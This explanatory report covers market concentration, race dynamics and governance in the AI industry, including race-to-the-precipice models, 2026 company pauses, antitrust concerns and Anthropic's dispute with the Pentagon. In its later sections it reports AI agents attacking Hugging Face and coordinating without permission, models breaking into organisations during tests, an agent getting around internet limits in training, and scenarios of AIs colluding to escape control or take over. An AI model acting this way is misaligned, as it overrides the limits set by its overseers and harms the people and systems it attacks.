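Evenly matched companies can still fail to restrain one another if they all depend on the same supplier. Economists measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. If three firms have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a market, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. Dividing 10,000 by 3,800 gives 2.6, so the market is about as concentrated as one with 2.6 equal firms. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

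Akimitsu applied this index to each stage of AI production, from mining to finished models. Most of the figures are lower bounds because they leave out the squared shares of small firms that the sources report only as a group.

| Stage | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| AI models, by usage | 19% (one company) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three companies) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three companies) | 2,030 |
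| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one company) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits next to an AI chip, and packaging joins the two. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the smallest patterns on chips. Gallium is a metal used in some chips, and its index is based on countries' shares instead of companies'. Akimitsu gives no index for AI chips, but puts one firm's share at 86 per cent, which on its own implies an index of at least 7,400.

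The low figure for AI models needs the most caution. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many models. Chinese models accounted for about 66 per cent of its usage in July 2026, which is unlikely to be true of AI use as a whole. Large customers often buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, and OpenRouter doesn't record those sales.

Judging by revenue, the market for models is probably more concentrated than Akimitsu's figure suggests, though much less concentrated than the supply of the best chips. Anthropic earned about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $10 billion. If all other developers together earned another $10 billion from AI models, the index would be at least 2,840. It would fall to about 1,330 only if the others earned as much as those two combined and were all very small.

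The result also depends on whether one counts companies or countries. In data on the origins of leading models, the index is around 500 when each developer counts separately. When developers are grouped by country, it rose from about 2,980 in 2023 to about 5,540 in 2026, although the 2026 figure covers only part of the year. Two countries with equal shares would score 5,000. Dozens of developers therefore answer to two governments, which matters if either government decides to direct them.

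### How a chokepoint affects every company at once

A chokepoint is an input that nearly all AI companies need and very few firms supply. Akimitsu argues that losing the supply is usually a greater danger than having to pay more for it. If gallium made up 0.1 per cent of the cost of a chip, tripling its price would make the chip only 0.2 per cent more expensive, but a factory that needed gallium and could not get any would have to stop. China began to require export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024. The price rose sharply outside China, yet American spending on AI kept growing, so control of a chokepoint doesn't guarantee immediate power over those who depend on it.

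The Dutch restrictions on ASML are better evidence that one decision can affect many AI companies at once. ASML has never delivered an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has withheld permission since 2019, so every Chinese developer that wants domestic chips has the same problem. Chinese companies have also bought, rented or smuggled foreign chips, so it is hard to say how much of the seven-month gap the restrictions explain.

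Some companies have tried to depend less on Nvidia. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and Anthropic uses both, along with Nvidia's. But TSMC manufactures the chips for Google, Amazon and Nvidia, so an earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan would affect them all. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications for the European Union* (Marciniak, 2026) notes that a choice of several models can hide a shared dependence on one cloud provider or chip supplier. In November 2025, for instance, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude.

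During a shortage, Nvidia or TSMC could also decide which AI company grows. In theory, either could impose the same condition on all of them, such as a limit on what they train. Both have a strong commercial reason not to favour one company enough to defeat the rest, because a supplier with a single customer has less power to set its price. Nvidia therefore has an interest in preventing Altman's third outcome. That interest might not be enough if a government took control of the supply, or if one AI company became rich enough to buy nearly all of it.

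### Who owns shares in whom

The large technology companies have invested in the AI companies that they also supply and compete with. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of it. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Investor | In OpenAI | In Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about 27% (October 2025) | up to $5 billion announced in November 2025, and more shares in November 2026 |
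| Nvidia | $30 billion announced in February 2026 | up to $10 billion announced in November 2025, and more shares in November 2026 |
| Amazon | up to $50 billion announced in February 2026 | $8 billion by the end of 2024 |
| Google | none announced | about 14% (early 2025), and more shares in November 2026 |

The ownership percentages predate the latest share sales, which reduce an existing owner's percentage unless it buys enough new shares to maintain it. The dollar figures are the amounts investors announced, and some of the money depended on later conditions.

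A company that owns a stake in a competitor gains less by competing with it. Suppose Microsoft's own AI products took $100 million of profit away from OpenAI. With a 27 per cent stake, Microsoft would lose $27 million through its shares, so it would gain only $73 million overall. An investor with equal stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic would gain nothing when one took profit from the other, and would lose money if a price war reduced both companies' profits.

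Such an investor would also need to be able to influence what the companies do. In early 2025, Google's stake in Anthropic carried no voting rights or board seat, and Anthropic's founders now hold just over half of the votes. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the company's board. In March 2025, Britain's competition authority concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it.

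Investors' contracts with AI companies may give them more influence than votes do. In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They found that the investors had various rights to be consulted, to share revenue and to see sensitive information. The AI companies also had to spend much of the money they received on the investors' cloud services. An AI company might hesitate to expose misconduct by a business that provides its computers and knows its plans. In a crisis, a large investor may be able to influence an AI company without using votes or contracts. Microsoft's job offers helped Altman return to OpenAI in 2023, although most employees also wanted him back.

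### Shareholders in common

The hyperscalers and Nvidia also have many of the same shareholders. In 2025 the investment companies Vanguard and BlackRock were among the largest owners of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Nvidia, each usually holding 6 to 9 per cent of a company. They hold most of these shares in index funds, for millions of savers. A fund that owns every competitor does best when the whole industry is profitable, so it has little reason to encourage a price war.

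Economists disagree about whether having shareholders in common changes how companies behave. In 2018, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu estimated that shared shareholders raised American airline ticket prices by 3 to 7 per cent. In 2022, Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone re-examined the airlines and found no such effect. They argued that the earlier result came mainly from the way its measure used market shares, which change for many reasons unrelated to who owns the airlines.

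Either way, the effect is probably weaker among AI companies. Zuckerberg can outvote all of Meta's other shareholders combined, and Alphabet's founders can outvote all of theirs. Index funds would also find it hard to restrain companies that think they are competing for the most valuable technology in history. If the funds wanted less competition, the hyperscalers' spending in 2026 suggests they have had little success.

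### Have the companies acted as one?

Most of the public evidence points to real competition between AI companies. Microsoft invested in Anthropic while it was OpenAI's largest corporate shareholder, and Google competes hard with Anthropic despite owning part of it. Prices are also under pressure. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens (word fragments) that a customer sends to Fable 5.2, down from $10 for the previous version, according to TecAdmin. Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon at $2. These prices aren't adjusted for quality, but one wouldn't expect them from a cartel.

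The clearest case of cooperation is a plan by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for a joint body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They have modelled it on FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers, and expect to launch it in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Infobae. Meta and Nvidia oppose it, arguing that it would protect the three largest developers from smaller competitors.

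Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Shared safety standards could stop a careless company from gaining an advantage, but standards that are expensive to meet could also keep new companies out. Meta might have to meet standards that its competitors wrote, and Nvidia sells chips to the smaller companies that the standards might discourage. Inc. Russia, citing The Information, reports that the three founders have yet to agree on key points. This suggests that they are still pursuing separate interests, though they could still agree on a standard that suits all three.

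AI systems from different companies might also cooperate against the companies' wishes, which would make them poor checks on one another. Developers train their systems in broadly similar ways, and Cotra worries that this could give systems in opposing armies similar reasons to escape human control. They might then help each other even if their goals differed, as they do in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the clearest case of unauthorised cooperation so far, is evidence that AI agents can coordinate without permission. But it involved hundreds of agents from OpenAI alone, so it is not evidence that competing companies' agents would do so.

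## Does competition make dangerous AI more likely?

Competition may stop an AI company from abusing its power and still make its AI more dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a company that delays a release for more testing and loses market share to less cautious competitors. Researchers call this pressure to cut precautions to finish first "race dynamics". The greatest fear is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended and people can no longer stop them. Such a disaster would hurt everyone, but a company in a hurry has little reason to consider the harm to others.

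### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this worry into a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability level, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' safety levels don't affect this risk, because those teams never finish their AIs.

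Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. A large µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. The model's enmity parameter, e, measures how much the teams mind losing to one another. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds. With e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and with e = 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

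In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose one of n equally cautious teams lowers its safety by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it gains 0.01 × se/µ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra 0.01 risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.01/n. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain and the reduction are equal, which happens at s = µ/(en). If this value exceeds 1, they take full precautions.

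With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, because it has a 50 per cent chance of winning and, if it wins, a 50 per cent chance that its AI works. If both teams chose complete safety, each would have an expected payoff of 0.5. But a team that did so alone would win only one time in eight, so neither does. The chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent with three teams and 80 per cent with five.

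### When an extra team does little harm

An extra team adds less risk when there are already many. By the same formula, a third team adds 17 percentage points to the risk and a tenth adds about one point. Extra teams may also add no risk if skill matters a lot and the teams don't much mind losing. For example, with µ = 4 and e = 0.5, up to eight teams would all take full precautions.

The results change when teams have more information. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risks because they have little other hope of winning. An extra team then puts more pressure on everyone, but it also makes the winner more likely to be a strong team, which has less need to take risks. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader only needs to be fast enough to discourage the team in second place. Its level of safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum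 of 1, so a leader with no lead takes no precautions.

The table applies the three formulas with e = 0.5.

| Teams | Skill matters little (µ = 1): no information | Own capability known | All capabilities known | Skill matters a lot (µ = 4): no information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% | 0% | 3% | 17% |
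| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% | 0% | 4% | 27% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when the teams have no information, which surprised Armstrong and his co-authors. Enmity (e) is as important as the number of teams. With µ = 1 and no information, reducing e from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk for three teams from 67 to 33 per cent, while removing one team and keeping e at 1 lowers it only to 50 per cent.

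The model leaves out regulation, teams' ability to revise their choices in response to one another, and the possibility that precautions make a product more attractive. It also has only one winner, whereas the company with the best AI model has changed every few weeks.

### Later models

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win. When the number of companies is below that threshold, giving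 each one more resources can make AI safer. Limits on compute could therefore make AI less safe in an industry with only a few companies.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate the size of these effects. He considers the period between AI that can do the engineering work of AI research and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Slowing down gives safety research time to catch up, but a company that slows down loses some of its chance to dominate the market.

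A company in Gan's model accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total danger by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π. Here N is the number of companies, r is how much a month's wait costs a company in interest, κ is how much a month's head start helps a company win, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. For three companies, Gan uses r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, so the required reduction is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month. If one rule bound all three, no company would gain or lose a head start, and they would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25 per cent.

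| Companies | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The direction of these results is more believable than their size. The row for three racing companies is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that three companies would race at that speed. The common rule is extreme, since it cuts research to 0.06 per cent of the companies' compute. A rule that allowed at most a year's delay would leave the chance of catastrophe at 47 per cent. If Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to 4 per cent, a much smaller gain.

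Gan also assumes that adding a company doesn't increase the risk if everyone keeps the same pace. When he instead assumes that each company adds its own risk, companies may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case he calculates.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful conclusion for two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the best AI gets ahead of it. Suppose safety research moves half as fast as AI could, and racing together would raise each company's profits by 10 per cent a year, while keeping pace with safety research would raise them by 5 per cent. The companies are then better off holding back together if the risk of disaster from racing is more than about 5 per cent a year.

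Each company might still be tempted to race while the other waits. But the other would notice and could start racing too, and that prospect can deter both. Fudenberg and Koh find that both companies race if the danger is low and hold back if it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

Information about competitors' progress therefore makes it easier for companies to hold back in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas it increases risk-taking in *Racing to the Precipice*. Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once, so learning that a competitor is close only gives them a reason to take more risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to what they see, so holding back becomes harder if a company can hide its progress for a while. This model seems more realistic in that AI companies make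 repeated choices, but they can also hide models that they use only internally.

Researchers also disagree about whether a large enough danger would stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it won't if the competitors think coming second would be unboundedly bad. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a game in which the loser of a safe race can still do fairly well and self-interest can favour a moratorium. The disagreement is largely about how much competitors have to fear from a hostile winner. Google could probably lose the race and remain a profitable company, but it would be in much more danger if the winner set out to destroy its competitors' chips, as in the third outcome Altman described to his staff.

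There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players' unsafe choices were associated with their position in the race and their opponent's behaviour. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance. An unsafe choice also put only the player who made it at risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people behave when a disaster would affect everyone.

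### When the most optimistic company decides

Competition can be dangerous even if every company wants only what is best for the world. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a situation in which several people could each take an action that would affect everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of how much good it would do. If they act independently, the most favourable estimate determines whether the action is taken, and that estimate is likely to be too high.

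Suppose that releasing an AI model would do harm, with a true value of −1. Each company's estimate equals the true value plus an independent random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A company releases the model if its estimate is above zero, which happens 15.9 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of N companies releases it is 1 − 0.841^N.

| Companies able to release the model | Chance that at least one does |
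|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

The arithmetic is the same as for the general who needs only one willing company to help with his coup, but here nobody means any harm. The companies' errors are probably correlated, because they run similar tests and read the same research. This weakens the curse but makes it more likely that they all overlook the same danger.

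The curse can also prevent useful actions. If a pause works only when all five leading companies join, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a pause is unnecessary, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will refuse.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The companies could share what they know before deciding. Each could demand a wider margin of safety because others might also act. In one of the paper's examples, an actor who would proceed on any estimate above zero if alone should require an estimate above 0.54 if there is one other actor and above 1 if there are three. The companies could also vote and accept the result. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended some genetic engineering research until a conference the following February agreed on guidelines. But most of them were academics, and none stood to lose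 billions of dollars in sales.

Deferring to the majority would have prevented some good decisions too. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret official history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that people acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this its main objection. The objection is a good reason not to silence whistleblowers, but a weaker reason to let any one company release a dangerous model. A leaked document can embarrass a government, but nobody may be able to undo the release of an AI system that escapes human control.

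### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic behaved much as the race models predict. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it revised that policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the case in which every team knows the others' capabilities and the leader can only be as careful as its lead allows. Models usually lead for just a few weeks, at least on public tests, so Anthropic may seldom have the lead that a pause now requires.

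But the companies did slow down later in the year. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It may have been responding to its own incidents rather than following OpenAI, because it had disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests.

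OpenAI stopped again in September after one of its agents got around limits on internet access during training, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident it had better safeguards. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Its main competitors did not hold back their models. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, and by mid-November Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all released new flagship models.

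Competitors were much quicker to match promises. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who check a company's safety practices from inside it. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Fudenberg and Koh say it urges the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development.

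Anthropic went further on 30 November and postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei said no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic might extend it. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models to making them safer, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller research projects continued. OpenAI responded within hours by proposing limits on how much smarter than humans AI may become, but it did not announce a delay of its own.

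Anthropic's delay is the best evidence against the simple race models, because the company slowed down without a significant lead or an incident to force it. The six-week delay was nearly as long as a model typically stays at the top of Epoch AI's index. But it came days after Anthropic raised a record sum from investors, when the company could more easily afford to wait. Pressure from staff may also have contributed. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and some want to stop training new ones.

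Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect competitors to slow down when a company credibly commits to caution. Gan expects a smaller response. In his model, if one of three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut research only from 50 to 35 per cent of their compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. So far the events of 2026 fit Gan's model better. Competitors readily promised more oversight, which barely slows them, but it is not clear that any of them slowed down because another company did. OpenAI's pauses are also consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's result that companies hold back when danger is high, because OpenAI paused just after its own agents had shown how dangerous they could be.

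If Gan's assumptions are roughly right, the pauses were too short to change the risk much. In his model, a six-week delay by all three companies would lower the chance of catastrophe by about three percentage points, and a delay by only one company would lower it by about one point. A short pause could reduce the risk more if the company used it to fix a serious fault.

### Why slowing down together may be illegal

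Competition law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to give customers less, and an agreement among AI companies to delay better models could do that. Within a week of Amodei's essay, Loupia's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* (2026) reported that American specialists feared a collective slowdown might be an illegal agreement between competitors. Two days later, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) described a lawsuit alleging that the four companies had coordinated a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers.

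The suit would need to show that the companies had an agreement. A company can lawfully decide on its own to copy a competitor, so Altman's public reply to Amodei does not by itself prove an agreement. Private talks are legally riskier, and International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reported that leading companies had privately discussed creating a joint safety body while their leaders publicly called for slower development.

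American courts have been sceptical when competitors say they limited competition for the public's safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that an industry cannot defend such a ban by claiming that competition itself is harmful. A joint slowdown can also make people less safe. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American car makers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution. The companies settled without admitting the accusation and agreed not to restrain one another's work on such equipment.

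Courts treat some kinds of cooperation more leniently. Gan notes that American law judges qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. He thinks the law should distinguish rules about the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. In his model, a common rule on pace frees compute for customers, who can use existing models more while they wait for better ones. But the model doesn't include prices, so it cannot show that customers would be better off. Competitors that meet regularly to discuss research could also end up discussing prices.

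The companies could avoid this problem by lobbying Congress to impose the slowdown, which American law generally lets competitors do together. In his November essay, Amodei asked for mandatory audits, embedded evaluators, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. The pause would directly slow the feedback that could turn a small lead into a large one. By early December Congress had passed no such law, according to Ya Libnan, and the voluntary White House accord of September did not limit the speed of development.

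David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford audits that smaller ones cannot. Bueno de Mesquita more charitably suggests that companies may want common rules because each would then feel less pressure to sacrifice safety. The same company may have both motives. A rule on the pace of research would be less open to Sacks's objection if it applied only to companies that train the most capable models, though it would still protect those companies from competition with one another.

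An American law would not bind Chinese developers, who are about seven months behind. If they kept their current pace and each new generation of American models had to wait 60 to 90 days, three or four of these delays would close the gap. Chinese developers might also slow down if they had been relying on American advances, but that is not guaranteed.

### Which danger to put first

People who fear losing control of AI more than they fear concentrated power tend to want a slowdown even if it somewhat reduces competition. Paul Christiano, who used to run AI safety work at a US government agency and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, gave three lectures in a personal capacity in November 2026. He said there was a high risk that AI systems would take over within three years. If developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he thought the chance of a takeover would be roughly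 50%, although he stressed that any such number was subjective opinion.

Christiano wants to slow down before AI becomes much more dangerous. According to a summary of one of his interviews on the blog thezvi, waiting could make this harder, because if a company builds a very dangerous model and then pauses, a thief could steal the weights and leave the company in a close race against someone less careful. He thinks companies need much better security before they can safely pause while holding such a model. He puts the risk of losing control over the next year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent.

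Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of AI escaping human control below 10 per cent and worry more about concentrated power. From their point of view, a badly designed slowdown could be dangerous in itself, because whoever decides which company may train the next model could use that authority to favour an ally.

Much of this disagreement is about probabilities, so people with the same values can reach opposite conclusions. As an invented example, suppose that merging the leading companies would cut the risk of losing control of AI by a fifth but raise the risk of a small group taking lasting control by five percentage points. Suppose also that two people consider these outcomes equally bad. If one puts the initial risk of losing control at 50 per cent, the merger would reduce it by 10 points, and that person would favour it. If the other puts the risk at 10 per cent, the merger would reduce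 it by only 2 points, and that person would oppose it.

Companies could also slow down without merging. Gan's common rule keeps all three companies, and in his model it reduces the risk far more than going from three companies to two. Competitors could still test one another's models and offer customers an alternative, provided somebody could verify that none was secretly racing ahead.

The same embedded evaluators could look both for signs that a model might escape control and for hidden loyalties to the company's leaders. If competitors trusted their reports, each would also have less reason to suspect the others of cheating on a pause. But the evaluators would learn how close the race was, and in *Racing to the Precipice* such knowledge makes the leader take more risks. Companies might therefore accept evaluators more readily if they reported to a regulator instead of to competitors.

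## Do several companies protect the public from a government, or from companies and government acting together?

AI companies have commercial reasons to resist one another, but fewer reasons to resist a government that buys from them, regulates them and can ruin them. A government that wants help with an abusive plan may also need only one company to agree.

### How likely is each route?

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Forethought, the research group where Hadshar works, published the essay in its newsletter. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. The second assumption excludes the loss of control that worries Christiano, so the estimate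 cannot be compared directly with his figures.

Most of the 23 per cent comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and the head of a democratic government teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes led only by the head of a company total about 8 per cent, leaving about 15 per cent for all the others.

The main reason for the lower figure is that a company has to get past its own government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. A president who works with a company doesn't face that obstacle, and would bring legal authority and command of the armed forces. Dean Ball argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that rulers have always needed the cooperation of officials and soldiers. The company's AI could replace some of those people.

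These numbers are judgements, because there are no past cases to count. The author describes them as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and gives wide ranges. Such models can be very sensitive to their inputs. If four steps must all happen and each has a 50 per cent chance, the overall chance is about 6 per cent, but at 70 per cent each it is about 24 per cent. The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total, because readers can check the argument behind it.

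Cotra's scenario of secretly loyal AI gives a reason to doubt that argument, since a government that already depended on such AI might neither see the danger nor be able to act. The disagreement is largely about timing, because a government has the advantage before it becomes dependent and may lose it by waiting.

Competition between companies helps most when the head of one company leads an attempt to take power, because both its competitors and the government would be obstacles. It helps less when a president leads the attempt with a willing company as a partner. Other companies could still expose the plan or supply the president's opponents, but only if they were prepared to defy the government.

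### What Anthropic refused

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic was the first of the leading AI companies to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic did not allow customers to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

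The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February 2026. He argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had fallen behind what AI could do with personal data. American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. He did not object to lawful foreign intelligence work.

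The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk" and that military contractors must cut commercial ties with it. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* notes that the government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries. Hegseth issued a formal determination on 3 March. His department then gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in defence work.

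Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. Lin found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, according to Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the department's other order, as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports.

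| | California ruling, 27 August | Washington ruling, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk under the law | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law cover what Anthropic did? | No, it was enforcing a contract in good faith | Yes, it trained restrictions into Claude |
| Why did the department act? | To retaliate for public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
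| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| Outcome | Anthropic largely won | The department won |

The California court had strong evidence of retaliation. In an internal memo, the department cited Anthropic's dealings with the press as the reason for raising the company's risk level. Judge Lin also found that the department had misunderstood how the technology worked, and that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if asked.

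The Washington court focused on whether the department could rely on Claude. The two sides had disagreed over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage".

But his reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. The 2018 law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation, and he held that this includes training a model not to do certain things, even with good motives. Nearly every AI company trains its models this way. The government would still have to find that the risk was significant and that no milder measure would be enough. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the label. She thought Congress had meant the law for threats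 such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

The appeal ruling kept Claude out of the department's systems and its contractors' defence work, while the California ruling removed the order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. On the day of the appeal ruling, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Anthropic was considering its options.

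### A refusal when other companies are available

Other companies took the work quickly. xAI had already accepted the department's terms for classified use, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Trump's order. Altman said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. OpenAI tightened the wording on surveillance a few days later, after criticism from the public and its own staff. But the contract allowed all lawful purposes, so its protections depended heavily on what the law forbids. Gaps in the law were one of Amodei's reasons for refusing.

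Anthropic's refusal therefore did little to limit what the department could do. It may have had an indirect effect, because the publicity pressured OpenAI to explain and amend its terms, but nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether OpenAI would have obtained the same terms anyway.

If Anthropic had been the only supplier, the department would have found its refusal much harder to get around and would have had a much stronger reason to force it to comply. Before the deadline, officials threatened to do that under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government require companies to put its orders first. Amodei pointed out that they were simultaneously threatening to label Claude a security risk and to compel its supply because it was essential to security. Once OpenAI had agreed, the government had less need to compel any company.

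Anthropic could also afford to lose the $200 million contract, which was worth about as much as the company earned in a day in the third quarter of 2026. Hegseth's order to military contractors was far more dangerous, because Anthropic rents its computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which do business with the department. If they had cut commercial ties, Anthropic could not have run its models, but a court removed that threat. Microsoft supported Anthropic in a legal brief, as did dozens of employees of OpenAI and Google, but none of these companies could have overruled the president.

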